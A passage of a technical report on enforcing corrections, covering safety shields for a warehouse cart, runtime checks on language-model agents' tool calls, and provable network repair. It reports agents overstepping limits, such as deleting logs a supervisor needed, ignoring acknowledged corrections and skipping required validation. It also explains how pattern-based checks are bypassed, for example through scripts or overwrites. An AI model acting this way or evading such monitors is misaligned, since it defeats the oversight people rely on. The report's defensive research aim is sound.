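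Recent filters let the user change the rule without retraining. With *AnySafe* (Agrawal, Seo and colleagues, 2025), the user shows the robot a picture of an outcome to avoid, such as objects in the wrong part of a table. The filter was trained on many such pictures inside a learned model of the world. In a simulated driving task, it kept the car safe from 92.4% of the starting positions where safety was possible, compared with 90.8% for a similar filter trained on one fixed rule, so the flexibility didn't make the car less safe there. *AnySafe* also calibrates how similar a situation must be to the picture to count as a failure. The calibration guarantees that the system recognizes a chosen share of failures, such as 90%, but not that the filter then acts correctly. The method is also limited to pictures like those in its training data, and a photograph of the cart in the bay wouldn't show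 how fast the cart was going.

*Towards General Language-Conditioned Latent Safety Filters* (Tabbara, Yang and Sibai, 2026) replaces the picture with a sentence, such as "avoid the milk box". One network learns V for many such sentences. The results for a simulated robot arm, over 50 scenes per task, show how far this is from a guarantee:

| Task and input | Collisions, no filter | Collisions, with filter | Task success, no filter | Task success, with filter |
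|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moving a block, exact positions | 76% | 46% | 100% | 60% |
| Moving a block, camera images | 76% | 46% | 100% | 40% |
| Wiping a table, exact positions | 84% | 48% | 62% | 9% |
| Wiping a table, camera images | 84% | 72% | 62% | 6% |

In the last row, the filter prevented few collisions and almost stopped the robot from wiping. Tabbara and colleagues also tested whether the filter enforced only the rule it had received. In the block task, they steered the arm toward either the forbidden object or a permitted one. The arm hit the forbidden object in 26% of runs and reached the permitted one in 74%, so the filter clearly distinguished between them. With objects the filter hadn't seen in training, the figures were 52% and 60%, so it distinguished between them much less.

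They had also hoped to use vision-language models to judge which situations count as failures. The best of the eleven they tried recognized only 56% of failures, so they used measured distances to train the filter instead. For a speed limit, the explicit form used by Feng and colleagues looks more promising than a fully learned filter, although nobody has compared the two on the same task.

### When the model is wrong

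Suppose the shield assumes that the brakes deliver 1 m/s², but they are worn and deliver only 0.8. The shield lets the cart hold 3 m/s until it is 4 meters from the bay and then brakes as hard as it can. At the line,

v² = 3² − 2 × 0.8 × 4 = 2.6

so the cart enters at about 1.6 m/s and needs another meter to get down to the limit. The shield has worked exactly as designed. *Safe Embodied AI for Long-horizon Tasks* (Kim, Park and colleagues, 2026), a survey of robot safety, accordingly describes shields as rigorous tools "under modeled dynamics".

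The usual remedy is a robust margin. If the engineers assume braking of 0.8 m/s² from the start, the cart begins to brake at 5 meters, which adds less than 0.2 seconds to each trip. The proof then holds for all brakes at least that strong. The gradual barrier filter has some slack even without this margin, because it starts slowing the cart earlier. With α = 1 and the same worn brakes, the cart would enter at about 0.95 m/s. But no theorem guarantees this slack, and with brakes of 0.5 m/s² the cart would enter at about 1.7 m/s.

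Errors in perception have similar effects. If the cart estimates that it is 4 meters from the bay when it is 3.5 meters away, it enters at 1.4 m/s even with perfect brakes. An extra half meter of margin prevents this, but no margin helps if the cart does not detect the bay. Blocking too much space also causes problems. When Feng and colleagues combined the box-drawing method of Santos and colleagues with their own filter, 45% of runs with forbidden zones timed out because the boxes blocked usable paths, compared with 5% when the outlines were more precise.

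Some failures are possible but too unlikely to plan for. If the model allows complete brake failure, the opponent in the safety game can always choose it, and a strict shield would keep the cart at 1 m/s in every corridor leading to the bay. A *probabilistic shield* instead blocks an action only if the risk of an eventual violation is above a threshold. *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) provides software that automatically builds the model of a small grid world and computes such shields for thresholds the user sets. One of its test worlds has a slippery floor next to lava.

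But a threshold for each action doesn't limit the risk of a whole trip. Suppose the shield allows any action with a risk of up to 1%, calculated as if the policy will behave carefully afterwards. The policy can still take another such risk at the next step. Over 100 decisions, the chance of a violation could reach 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%.

### When the policy and the shield work against each other

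A shield can keep its guarantee even if the parcel never arrives, because a cart that stands still in the corridor never speeds in the bay. In tests by Feng and colleagues, vague instructions such as "Be extra careful near stairs" led to a timeout in 2 of 10 runs because the filter kept overriding the planner, although a usable path existed. If a second rule required the cart to get out of a reversing truck's way quickly, some states might have no allowed action.

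The policy may also repeatedly choose actions that the shield has to override. Suppose the cart is moving at 0.95 m/s in the bay and its policy still targets 3 m/s. Accelerating for a tenth of a second would bring it to 1.05 m/s, so a simple shield brakes instead and the cart slows to 0.85. The policy accelerates back to 0.95, and the shield brakes again. Control engineers call this *chattering*. A filter that changes the policy's action as little as possible avoids it here by letting the cart accelerate to exactly 1 m/s.

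Another reply is to train the policy with the shield in place. Oh and colleagues proved that the best policy an agent can learn this way performs as well in the long run as the best safe policy, provided the shield is *perfect*, meaning that it replaces every unsafe action with a safe one and never changes a safe one. Such a shield makes every policy behave safely and leaves safe policies unchanged, so the agent can reach exactly the same behaviors as if it had chosen among safe policies only. The theorem also requires that the agent start in the safe set, that rewards be bounded and that the environment not change over time. The shield has to stay on after training, because the policy may still propose unsafe actions.

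They tested this on a simulated car with two tasks. One filter checked each proposed action by simulating whether the car could still stop safely, and it allowed no violations in any training run. A filter based on a learned estimate of V allowed some violations, though fewer than Constrained Policy Optimization or ordinary training. With either filter, the car ended up performing at least as well as with those methods.

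*Constrained Exploration in Reinforcement Learning with Optimality Preservation* (Chen, 2023) studies a stronger requirement, that a supervised agent can still learn the policy that would be best without any rule. It can if each action remains available on some visits to each state. Under the rule "never turn right twice in a row", for example, an agent can still turn right in a given square if it arrived there by going up. Chen gives an exact condition for this, but checking it requires a known, deterministic environment. The speed limit cannot meet the condition because the shield blocks 3 m/s in the bay on every visit, and driving at 3 m/s was the best way across.

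The best safe policy may not be what the supervisor asked for. If the 8-second detour around the bay exists, a cart retrained under a perfect shield will learn to take it, as it did with a penalty. If the engineers install the shield without retraining the policy, the cart will keep taking its old route through the bay, at 1 m/s. They then have to accept whatever the old policy does when the cart comes out 8 seconds late.

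## Can corrections to language-model agents be turned into automatic checks?

Suppose the warehouse also has a language-model agent that manages the cart's maps, settings and driving logs. The agent acts through *tool calls*, which are structured requests, such as "run this command", that ordinary software carries out. The agent deletes a month of speed logs to free up disk space. The supervisor, who needed those logs, tells the agent, "Never delete files without asking."

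In one respect, this is easier to enforce than a speed limit. A tool call is text that a program can read before the call runs, so a shield can refuse it without needing a model of brakes or wet floors. The hard part is turning the supervisor's sentence into something a program can test.

### Remembering a correction is not the same as following it

The simplest approach is to add the sentence to the agent's instructions, or to store it in a memory that the agent consults in later sessions. Zhou, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Getting Better at Working With You*, measured how well this works. They went through about two months of one AI researcher's sessions with coding agents and found 142 cases in which the researcher had corrected the agent. From these they built 19 test tasks with 29 checks for recurring preferences, such as removing debug files before finishing. Six models then did the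 tasks under five conditions:

| What the agent received | Checks satisfied |
|---|---|
| The task only | 31.6% |
| Memories retrieved by Mem0, a memory system | 42.5% |
| The rules relevant to the task | 54.0% |
| All 29 rules | 55.0% |
| Relevant rules compiled into checks | 70.1% |

The agents satisfied almost a third of the checks without knowing about them. Giving the agents all the rules fixed only about a third of the remaining violations. They did no better with only the relevant rules, so the problem wasn't simply that they lost the important rules among the unimportant ones. Often an agent acknowledged a correction or repeated it in its plan, then dropped it while working. Zhou and colleagues call this the gap between access and compliance.

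Compiling the rules fixed more than half of the violations that occurred without any rules. In the original version of the experiment, the agent had to pass the checks before it could finish and had up to three retries. The compiled rules also spelled out when each rule applied and how to judge whether the agent had met it, so some of the 16-point gain over plain relevant rules may come from clearer wording. The absolute rates reflect one person's preferences.

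A more controlled experiment supports the same conclusion. In *How Strongly Should Task State Influence an LLM Agent?*, Zhang, Kweon and Han (2026) had agents work through a project plan in which each step had to happen once and in the right order. Given only the conversation, a model with 235 billion parameters got 38% of episodes entirely right. An accurate checklist raised this to 55%, and an explicit instruction at every turn raised it to 84%. Combining the instructions with a gate that refused any step that broke the plan raised it to 98%. In one episode, the agent noted that the checklist already marked a step as done, then booked it again. When the model reasoned before each turn, the gate's advantage over instructions was no longer significant, so the gate may matter less for better models.

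### How TellOnce turns a complaint into a check

Zhou and colleagues built a system called TellOnce that compiles such checks from a user's ordinary messages. It would handle the supervisor's complaint in six steps:

1. **Detect the correction.** A language model looks at each message for a preference that should outlast the current task. "Never delete files without asking" qualifies, while "for this refactor only, add no dependencies" doesn't.
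2. **Settle the scope and exceptions.** The model reads the recent conversation to work out what the user rejected and what is still acceptable, and has to support its reading with exact quotations. If it can't determine the scope reliably, it creates no rule. Here it has to decide whether "files" includes temporary files that the agent made itself.
3. **Reconcile it with older rules.** The system can keep, revise, replace or split an existing rule, or add a new one. If the supervisor has previously asked the agent to clean up debug files, that may become an exception to the new rule. The system drops an old requirement only if the user explicitly retracts it.
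4. **Compile a check.** Ordinary code can check a rule that has no conditions or exceptions and is easy to compute, such as a word limit. "Without asking" is a condition, so this rule needs a language model as its checker. A clear rule that the system can't check reliably remains as advice to the agent, and an ambiguous one stays inactive.
5. **Validate the check.** The compiler generates three to nine examples of obeying the rule, breaking it and not being subject to it. A separate reviewer labels them without seeing the compiler's answers, and then the actual check labels them too. A single disagreement rejects the check. The compiler has up to three rounds to produce one that passes.
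6. **Enforce the rule.** The check can run before an action, after the agent produces a file, or before it delivers its reply. A failed check can block the action or send the agent back to revise its work.

The last step doesn't block every violation. TellOnce makes at most three revision requests per user message, then records any remaining violation and lets the agent finish. If the checker lacks the evidence to decide, it returns "unknown", which doesn't block anything. The version used in the experiments could reject a tool call before it ran, but the checks in the released plugins for Claude Code, Codex and Copilot CLI run after a tool call or when the agent stops, which is too late to prevent the logs from being deleted.

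Zhou and colleagues tested an earlier version of the system, called TRACE, on two benchmarks. On a set of coding tasks, the researchers removed the tested preferences from the prompts, and agents without memory violated all of them. Agents with Mem0 violated about half, and agents with TRACE violated 37.6% while completing about as many tasks as agents without memory. In unfamiliar kinds of coding scenario, agents with TRACE violated only 2.0%. But on unfamiliar tasks from a second benchmark, where most constraints matched no existing rule, the violation rate stayed at 97.0%. A compiled correction can help whenever the same preference comes up again, but not with preferences the user has never expressed.

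The users in these experiments were simulated. When Zhou and colleagues compared the simulator with real sessions, it detected 95% of the moments when the person had made a correction, but its correction matched the person's preference in only about 67% of them. Real users may also react differently when an agent keeps getting blocked.

Many of the checks rely on a language model's judgment, and a model also scored whether the final work met each preference. *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree* (Im, 2026) gives reason for caution about such judgments. It tested models as judges of finished customer-service conversations, including 11 in which people had confirmed that the agent made a forbidden change to a database. GPT-4.1 mini approved at least 10 of the 11, even when it had the policy document. A much stronger model, GPT-5.6 Sol, caught all 11 when it had the policy, but it also rejected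 40 of 55 conversations in which the agent had done everything right. TellOnce gives its checker narrower questions and tests it on examples first, which should help, but a handful of generated examples can't show how often the check will be wrong in use.

### Rules that a program can decide

Engineers can avoid these judgments at run time by writing the rule as code. *AgentSpec* (Wang, Poskitt and Sun, 2025) provides a small language for this, in which each rule has a trigger, a predicate and an enforcement action. The trigger determines when to look, the predicate tests a condition, and the action determines what happens if the condition holds. A first attempt at the supervisor's rule might be:

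- **Trigger:** the agent is about to run a command.
- **Predicate:** the command contains the word `rm`, the usual Unix command for removing files.
- **Action:** hold the command and ask the supervisor.

This rule gives the same answer every time, and nothing the agent believes about its task can change that answer. But it doesn't capture what the supervisor meant:

| Command | Effect | Under the rule | What she would want |
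|---|---|---|---|
| `rm speed_logs.csv` | Deletes the logs | Held | Held |
| `find logs -delete` | Deletes the whole log folder | Runs | Held |
| `cp empty.csv speed_logs.csv` | Overwrites the logs with an empty file | Runs | Held |
| `python cleanup.py` | Runs a script that deletes the logs | Runs | Held |
| `git rm --cached notes.txt` | Stops tracking a file but leaves it on the disk | Held | Runs |
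| `rm /tmp/debug_test.txt` | Deletes a test file the agent made a minute ago | Held | Probably runs |

A command line offers too many ways to destroy a file for engineers to catch them all by adding patterns. Replacing the agent's general command tool with a `delete_file` tool and a writing tool that can't overwrite existing files would be more effective. Engineers would then have few places to check, but the agent would lose many useful abilities.

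*AgentSpec* can also have a language model write the predicate as Python code, for example to enforce "do not throw valuable things into garbage can" on a household robot. The finished code behaves predictably, but how well it recognizes valuable things depends on what the model wrote.

The rule above always asks the supervisor, even if she has just approved the deletion. To recognize her approval, the check needs a record of earlier events. Kamath, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents*, built a system called Agent-C for rules about the order of actions. In the style of its rule language, the correction becomes:

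before(delete_file(path=p), True, f:ask_user(path=p), output(f) == "yes")

This means the agent must have asked about a file p and received the answer "yes" before deleting that same file, so approval to delete an old map doesn't cover the speed logs.

Agent-C translates such rules into logical formulas and checks them with an *SMT solver*, a program that determines whether a set of logical conditions can all be true together. When the language model begins to generate a tool call, the solver checks whether the call would break a rule, given everything the agent has done so far. If it would, Agent-C makes the model try again. Agent-C can change a single part of the call, such as the filename, if the model is open-weight, but has to request a new call if the model is closed.

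Kamath and colleagues tested Agent-C on simulated airline and retail customer service. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, compliance with the rules rose from 77.4% to 100%, and the share of tasks completed without a violation rose from 71.8% to 75.2%. For GPT-5, compliance rose from 83.7% to 100% and that share from 66.1% to 70.6%. Open-weight models complied 37.8% of the time on average without protection, 82.3% with *AgentSpec* and 100% with Agent-C. Agent-C should reach 100% by design, since it blocks any call that breaks a written rule. The gain in completed tasks is more informative, because blocking calls could easily have reduced the number completed.

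Some violations depend on what happens to a particular piece of data. *VIGIL* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that processed video for a self-driving car. The agent estimated the camera's motion, skipped the required validation of that estimate, and used it to mark moving objects. Every tool call was permitted on its own, and the final output passed its format check. VIGIL catches this by recording which step produced each item and which steps used it. An SMT solver then checks the whole record before the next call runs. The supervisor could use this kind of check to require that every file the agent deletes was on the list she approved, even if the agent built the list several steps earlier.

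On 152 labeled runs, VIGIL detected 95.8% of violations, and 89.6% of its alarms were correct. The solver is exact, so the errors presumably arise earlier, when VIGIL translates written requirements into rules and raw tool calls into events. VIGIL also can't observe what happens inside an opaque script, so `python cleanup.py` could still delete the logs without triggering an alarm.

### What the check guarantees

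The check guarantees that no call matching its pattern will run through the monitored interface. For the deletion rule, the agent must have no other way to delete files and no way to switch off the check, and a crash in the check must stop the call. The check must also use correct, current facts.

Facts can change between approval and action. Suppose the supervisor approves deleting an old map, and a colleague adds new measurements to the file before the agent deletes it. The record still shows the supervisor's approval. Zheng, Long and colleagues (2026), in *Stale Does Not Mean Unsafe*, tested this kind of problem on database operations such as publishing or deleting stored data. In each test, something changed just before the agent's action took effect, and some of the changes were harmless.

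They compared three types of guard. The first blocked an action if anything in the system had changed, and it stopped 100% of the actions that were still safe. The second blocked an action only if the relevant record had a new version number, and it stopped 80% of them. The third rechecked the conditions that made the action safe, and it stopped none of them. All three prevented every unsafe action covered by the stated conditions, but the third guard missed all five additional hazards that its conditions didn't mention. Rechecking the supervisor's reasons is less disruptive than reacting to every change, but it can miss hazards if some of her reasons haven't been written down.

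The guard also shouldn't rely on the agent's own account. When the version guard used the number in the agent's request instead of the one the system recorded, 4.9% of decisions led to an unsafe action because the models sometimes wrote the wrong number. Likewise, the deletion check should look for the supervisor's reply in the message log and ignore the agent's claim that she agreed.

Agent-C can guarantee only the rule it is given, and that rule can differ from what people wanted. One policy in the tests by Kamath and colleagues allows refunds only to the original payment method or an existing gift card. Their formal rule accepts the original method or any payment method whose name contains "gift_card". It doesn't check that the card exists, although the refund tool might.

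### Do such gates help or hinder the agent's work?

An agent that keeps running into blocked calls may finish fewer tasks. Two studies using the benchmark τ²-bench reached different conclusions about this. In τ²-bench, an agent serves simulated customers and changes a database according to a written policy. The benchmark's airline tools carry out many changes that the policy forbids, so an agent can cancel a flight in violation of the policy without getting an error message.

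Reddy, Challaram and Basu (2026), in *Reason Less, Verify More*, wrote four short programs that inspect each proposed change and the current database. One of them allows a cancellation only if the booking qualifies under the fare, timing and insurance rules. With these programs, GPT-4o mini's success rate on 50 airline tasks rose from 29.6% to 42.0%. A second test with three times as many runs gave almost the same gain. GPT-5.2 improved from 61.2% to 71.6%, though Reddy and colleagues ran that test only once.

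Im used a language model as the gate, and found no significant reduction in forbidden changes. The two designs differ in several ways:

| | Reddy and colleagues | Im |
|---|---|---|
| Agents | GPT-4o mini and GPT-5.2 | GPT-4.1 mini and GPT-4.1 |
| Gate | Four programs, each enforcing a specific rule | GPT-4.1 mini, judging whether a change is justified |
| Evidence | The proposed call and the current database | A shortened record of the conversation |
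| After a rejection | The call is blocked and the agent receives a reason | The agent can revise the call, and the strictest version eventually blocks it |
| Main measure | Whether the database ends up correct | Whether the agent made a change exactly when it should have |

The evidence available to the gate is probably an important part of the explanation. Im's verifier received at most the last 20 messages, each cut to 800 characters. In one retail conversation, the order's status appeared at character 950, so the verifier couldn't confirm it and repeatedly rejected a legitimate change. In another, it rejected valid requests because the messages in which the customer had proved their identity were missing. A program that reads the database would have found the order's status however much of the conversation was cut.

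The gate also approved changes it should have stopped. In the airline tasks, GPT-4.1 mini made forbidden changes in 31 of 150 conversations without gates and 24 with the strictest gate, a difference that could be due to chance. GPT-4.1 made them in 27 conversations both with and without the gate. In retail, where agents rarely made forbidden changes even without gates, GPT-4.1 lost 17 correct outcomes with the gate and gained 4, but this difference wasn't significant after correcting for the number of tests. Im didn't repeat the experiment with a repaired verifier, so we don't know how much of the result is due to the missing evidence. The two studies also used different agents and measures, and neither tested the other's type of gate.

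Programmed gates aren't always accurate either. Reddy and colleagues compared each blocked call with the correct solution to the task. The cancellation gate was right all 161 times and was the only gate whose removal lowered the success rate. The gate for baggage changes was right in 2 of 42 cases. If a gate crashed, the system let the call through, so even the best gate could guarantee compliance only while its code worked.

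Blocking the wrong action also doesn't show the agent the right one. On one airline task, the gate repeatedly blocked the agent, which failed all five attempts. But on another, where a customer gave false information to get a cancellation, the gate checked the database rather than the customer's claims. Agents with gates succeeded in all 16 attempts, compared with at most one for agents without them. In retail, where the tools already enforce many of the rules, success fell from 62.5% to 57.8% on eight tasks, largely because a programming error made a gate reject valid corrections.

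In the study by Zhang, Kweon and Han, a gate built from the same airline policy raised the larger model's success rate from 39% to 54%, but made no difference to a smaller model that rarely broke the policy. On another benchmark, where the agent had to recognize from free text when a task was due, enforcing a model's judgment made the smaller agent do worse than it did with only the conversation. The supervisor's deletion rule is a good candidate for a gate if deletions go through one tool and the system records her answers. "Don't delete anything important" is a much worse candidate, because enforcing it would require judging what is important.

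### Corrections about what a program computes

Some corrections are about what the agent produces rather than the actions it takes. Suppose the agent writes a program that calculates each cart's average speed, and the supervisor notices that it counts missing readings as zero. "Leave out missing readings" is a clear correction, but no pattern over commands can enforce it, because the command that saves the corrected program looks just like the one that saves the faulty program.

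TRACE matched patterns against command strings. Mitsui (2026), in *Pinning Decisions Before Failure*, points out that such patterns can't express what a function should return for a missing entry, or whether it should count from zero or one, so a check on these choices has to run the program. Mitsui therefore records each choice as a *decision pin*, which consists of the open question, an input for which the possible answers give different results, and the result the person chose.

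For the average speed, a language model would write two trial programs, one that treats missing readings as zero and one that leaves them out, and then look for an input on which their results differ. With the readings 3, missing and 1, the first program returns 1.33 and the second returns 2. With only the readings 3 and 1, both return 2, so that input wouldn't help. The supervisor would see the two different results and pick 2, and any later version of the program would have to return 2 for that input.

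Ordinary tests often don't settle such questions. Mitsui had three models write 600 sets of tests for small programming tasks that each deliberately left one question open, and 42.7% of the sets contained no test that separated the two possible answers. With the pin method, one model produced a usable pin for 34 of 40 tasks and another for 36. Mitsui then used the pins to classify 703 newly written programs, and the classifications agreed with the benchmark's own test 96% to 97% of the time.

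Pins can also guide the agent while it writes the program. When used this way, they had no measurable advantage over a written rule that stated its scope clearly. A vaguer rule, "invalid input must raise an exception", sometimes failed because the model treated two lists of different lengths as valid input. Vague rules can also undermine other rules in the same library. The main advantage of a pin is that the same record can both guide the agent and check the finished program.

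However, the check covers only one input. In Mitsui's tests, one pin accepted four programs that crashed instead of giving the error message the person had chosen for that input. Another rejected ten correct programs because the trial program that supplied the expected result had a bug. The supervisor's pin would accept a program that correctly skips one missing reading but divides by zero when a cart has no readings.

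## Can a controller be patched with a proof that the rest is unchanged?

Engineers can patch some trained controllers so that the output changes only in chosen situations, then prove that the controller satisfies the correction and that its output is the same everywhere else. Proving that it satisfies the correction is usually harder, because the patch can be built to add exactly zero outside the chosen situations. The first methods of this kind repaired networks that make a single prediction, such as image classifiers. A controller acts repeatedly, so a patch may have to change an action long before the violation it is meant to prevent.

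### Solving for the smallest change in the weights

The toy policy from earlier sets the speed to v = a + cz, where z is the amount of yellow paint in view. It starts with a = 3 and c = 0, and the bay has z = 1. Instead of training the policy, engineers can write the correction as an inequality for the changes Δa and Δc:

3 + Δa + Δc ≤ 1

Finding the smallest changes that satisfy a list of such inequalities is a *linear program*, which standard software solves efficiently. If "smallest" means minimizing the larger of the two changes, the answer is Δa = Δc = −1, so v = 2 − z. This policy provably obeys the limit, but it slows the corridors to 2 m/s, just as training on the bay alone did. If "smallest" means minimizing the sum of the two changes, ignoring signs, then Δc = −2 and Δa = −2 tie. The first leaves the corridors at 3 m/s, while the second makes the cart crawl everywhere, so keeping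 the change in the weights small doesn't guarantee a small change in behavior.

The engineers can protect the corridor by adding the condition 3 + Δa = 3, which gives v = 3 − 2z. If they also require 3 m/s in the packing aisle, where z = 0.5, the software reports that no solution exists. Training would have produced some compromise without showing that nothing better was possible.

In a real network, the output depends on the weights in a more complicated way. Many networks are built from ReLUs, units that pass on a positive input and output zero otherwise. Each pattern of active and inactive units covers one *linear region*, a set of inputs on which the network computes a linear function. Changing a weight changes that function and can also move the region's borders. In a one-input example from Sotoudeh and Thakur, raising one weight from 1 to 2 changed the slope in a region and moved its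 border from 1 to 0.5.

The solution is to use two copies of the network. The first stays unchanged and determines which units are active. The second computes the output using the same active units. If engineers change only one layer of the second copy, the output for any given input changes linearly with that layer's weights, so they can use a linear program again.

Sotoudeh and Thakur proved that the method either finds the smallest change to the chosen layer of the second copy that gives acceptable outputs for a finite list of inputs, or shows that no such change exists. For ReLU networks, the guarantee extends to whole areas of inputs, such as every position in the bay, because checking the corners of each linear region is enough. But the theorem doesn't limit how much the output changes for inputs that aren't on the list.

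### Working out a patch by hand

Fu and Li's REASSURE method (*Sound and Complete Neural Network Repair with Minimality and Locality Guarantees*, 2021) leaves the original weights unchanged and adds a small second network. The method combines a correction p(x) with a *support network* g(x), which is 1 in the region to be repaired and falls to 0 just outside it.

Let x be the cart's position along its route in meters, with the bay between 0 and 10. Suppose the bay is one linear region and the network outputs 3 m/s there and just outside.

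1. **Find the correction.** It has the form p(x) = cx + d, and 3 + p(x) must be at most 1 at both ends of the bay. The solution with the smallest maximum size is p(x) = −2 throughout.
2. **Build the support network.** Let s(x) = ReLU(γx + 1) − ReLU(γx). This is 0 up to x = −1/γ, rises to 1 at x = 0 and stays there. Using s(10 − x) for the other end of the bay gives g(x) = ReLU(s(x) + s(10 − x) − 1). With γ = 10, g falls from 1 to 0 within 10 centimeters of either end.
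3. **Combine them.** The patch is h(x) = ReLU(p + Kg − K) − ReLU(−p + Kg − K), where K is the largest size of p, here 2.

In the bay, g = 1 and h = ReLU(−2) − ReLU(2) = −2. Far from the bay, g = 0 and h = ReLU(−4) − ReLU(0) = 0. The engineers add h to the old output:

| Position | g | Patch | New output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 meter before the bay | 0 | 0 | 3 m/s |
| 5 centimeters before the bay | 0.5 | −1 | 2 m/s |
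| Anywhere in the bay | 1 | −2 | 1 m/s |
| 5 centimeters after the bay | 0.5 | −1 | 2 m/s |
| 1 meter after the bay | 0 | 0 | 3 m/s |

The narrow ramps keep the output continuous, which the two-copy method doesn't guarantee.

Fu and Li proved that the method can always find such a patch (completeness) and that the repaired network always meets the specification (soundness). If γ is large enough, linear regions that don't touch the repaired one keep exactly the same output, and neighboring regions that met the specification before still meet it, though their output may change. Fu and Li also proved that the largest change to the output is as small as possible for any repair that is linear on the region. They did not establish how large γ has to be.

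The condition "met the specification" protects less than it seems to, because the supervisor's rule covers only the bay. The second part of the side-effect theorem therefore doesn't protect the old speed in the 10 centimeters next to the bay. A small γ would widen that strip.

Fu and Li compared the two methods on a small aircraft collision-avoidance network. The network was supposed to advise "strong right" when another aircraft was near and approaching from the left, but it violated this rule in 87 linear regions. Both methods repaired every region they were given. To measure side effects, Fu and Li checked 79 regions where the network already obeyed the mirror-image rule. Sotoudeh and Thakur's method broke 4% of these when it repaired 10 regions, 8% when it repaired 20 or 50, and none when it repaired all 87. REASSURE never broke any. The network's accuracy was 97.9% before the repairs,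 fell to between 83% and 90% with Sotoudeh and Thakur's method, and stayed at about 98% with REASSURE.

The drawback is a larger network. Each patch added an average of 66 parameters to a network of about 3,000, so patching all 87 regions nearly tripled its size. The two-copy method doubles the network's size regardless of the number of repairs.

High-dimensional inputs cause another problem, because the number of corners of a box-shaped area doubles with each dimension, from 2 in one dimension to over a million in 20. In *Patch Synthesis for Property Repair of Deep Neural Networks*, Chi, Ma and colleagues (2024) criticize provable repair methods, including REASSURE, for depending on these corners, although Fu and Li also give a formulation that avoids listing them. Chi and colleagues instead train a separate patch for the area around each faulty image. A verifier calculates a bound on how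 badly the network could still fail in that area, and training lowers the bound. If it reaches zero, the repair is proved for the whole area. Their system also applies whichever patches seem suitable to images outside these areas. This may fix errors nobody has reported, but the network's behavior on those images is no longer guaranteed to stay the same.

### Why a correct output is not enough for a cart

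The patch above gives an acceptable speed for every position in the bay, yet the cart would still break the limit. The requested speed drops from 3 to 1 m/s over 10 centimeters, but the cart needs 4 meters to slow down that much, so it would cross the line at about 2.97 m/s. The patch has to act in the corridor, before the cart enters the losing set.

For the cart, the braking formula shows where that is. Engineers often have no such formula, so the repair method has to find the action that should have been different. Kresse and colleagues' method, ReachECO, does this for controllers that divide the possible states into cells and output one fixed action in each. The controllers in their paper are digital circuits made of small lookup tables and trained by reinforcement learning.

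Suppose the cart makes one decision per second and can change its speed by at most 1 m/s each time. It starts 8 meters from the bay at 3 m/s, and its policy always aims for 3 m/s. ReachECO would proceed as follows:

1. **Compute forward.** Find every state the cart could be in after each decision. The cart is 5 meters from the bay after one second and 2 meters after two. During the third second it enters the bay at 3 m/s, which breaks the rule.
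2. **Try another action at the last decision.** At 2 meters, even full braking leaves the cart entering at 2.2 m/s, so no alternative works.
3. **Go back one decision.** At 5 meters, the cart can brake for a second, which leaves it 2.5 meters away at 2 m/s. After another second of braking, it is 1 meter away at 1 m/s and hasn't broken the rule. ReachECO records every safe continuation it finds, not just one.
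4. **Solve for all the repairs together.** Each cell can have only one action, but different failures may call for different actions in the same cell. A solver looks for an assignment that satisfies all the recorded constraints, preferring actions close to the old ones. If none exists, ReachECO goes further back for some of the failures.
5. **Compute forward again,** starting at the earliest step the repair affects. Here the policy would speed up again just before the bay, which causes a new failure and another repair.

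The process ends when computing forward produces no new states, or after a preset number of steps. In practice, ReachECO computes with boxes, which are ranges of positions and speeds, and makes each box slightly too large so that it doesn't miss any state the cart could reach.

The finished patch has a simple form:

π′(x) = π₀(x) + Σ g_q(x) Δ_q

π₀ is the base policy, and the sum runs over the changed cells. For each cell q, g_q(x) is 1 if the state x lies in the cell and 0 otherwise, and Δ_q is the change in the action. In the cell for "5 meters away at 3 m/s", the old action is an acceleration of 0 and Δ is −1 m/s². In every state outside the changed cells, all the terms are zero and the output is exactly the old one. REASSURE's ramps aren't needed because the controller's output already jumps from one cell to the next.

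Kresse and colleagues compare the result to a shield compiled into the controller in advance. The cart doesn't need safety checks while driving, but the patch has to be correct from the start.

### What the theorems cover

The paper proves three main results about ReachECO.

The first is soundness. Any controller that ReachECO returns keeps the machine out of forbidden states from every chosen starting state, either for the preset number of steps or forever, depending on how the computation ended. This assumes that the model of the machine is right and that the boxes contain every possible next state. In tasks with a goal, the guarantee ends when the machine reaches the goal.

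The second is termination. ReachECO always finishes if the numbers of cells, actions and steps are finite and the solver finds a joint repair whenever one exists. It may finish by returning "unknown".

The third is completeness. If ReachECO tries every action, it finds a certified controller whenever some controller with the same cells and actions would pass the verifier's test. With a shorter list of candidate actions, this holds only if the list contains the ones that such a controller needs. An "unknown" result doesn't prove that no safe controller exists, because a finer grid or more accurate boxes might reveal one.

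No theorem guarantees that the patch is the smallest possible. The smallest repair is generally very hard to compute, so ReachECO searches for up to a minute and then accepts the best one it has found.

The proof depends on the starting states as much as on the model. If the engineers certify only deliveries that start at the depot, the proof doesn't cover a cart that a worker has pushed elsewhere.

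### ReachECO in simulation

Kresse and colleagues trained five cruise controllers to follow another car at a comfortable acceleration. Before repair, crash rates ranged from 12% to 33% over 1,000 test runs per controller. ReachECO repaired and certified all five. It took about 19 seconds per controller when given only the definition of a collision, with full braking as the only alternative action. In a variant where the researchers supplied the losing set, it took 2 seconds.

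They compared it with several other repairs. "States changed" again counts every state where the output changed by more than one millionth. The average change is measured on a scale where full braking is 1.

| Method | Losing set supplied | Certified | Time | States changed | Average change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReachECO | Yes | Yes | 2 s | 8.2% | 0.036 |
| Fine-tuning, circuit controllers | Yes | Yes | 25 s | 96.9% | 0.324 |
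| Fine-tuning, ReLU networks | Yes | Yes | 1,760 s | 47.8% | 0.036 |
| REASSURE, one ReLU network | Yes | No | 88 s | 1.2% | 0.003 |
| ReachECO | No | Yes | 19 s | 12.6% | 0.057 |
| Fine-tuning with a safety reward, ReLU networks | No | No | 47 s | 41.4% | 0.151 |

The first two rows give the fairest comparison because they concern the same type of controller. On average, fine-tuning changed the output nine times as much. REASSURE changed the output least, but it started from a network that was already safer than most of the circuits. Its patch also lacks a certificate because the verifier couldn't handle the patched network.

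Even for ReachECO, 12.6% is a lot for a local fix. Many states needed correcting because these controllers were quite unsafe to begin with. The percentage also doesn't reflect how often the car is in those states. For a supervisor, the change in ordinary driving would matter more.

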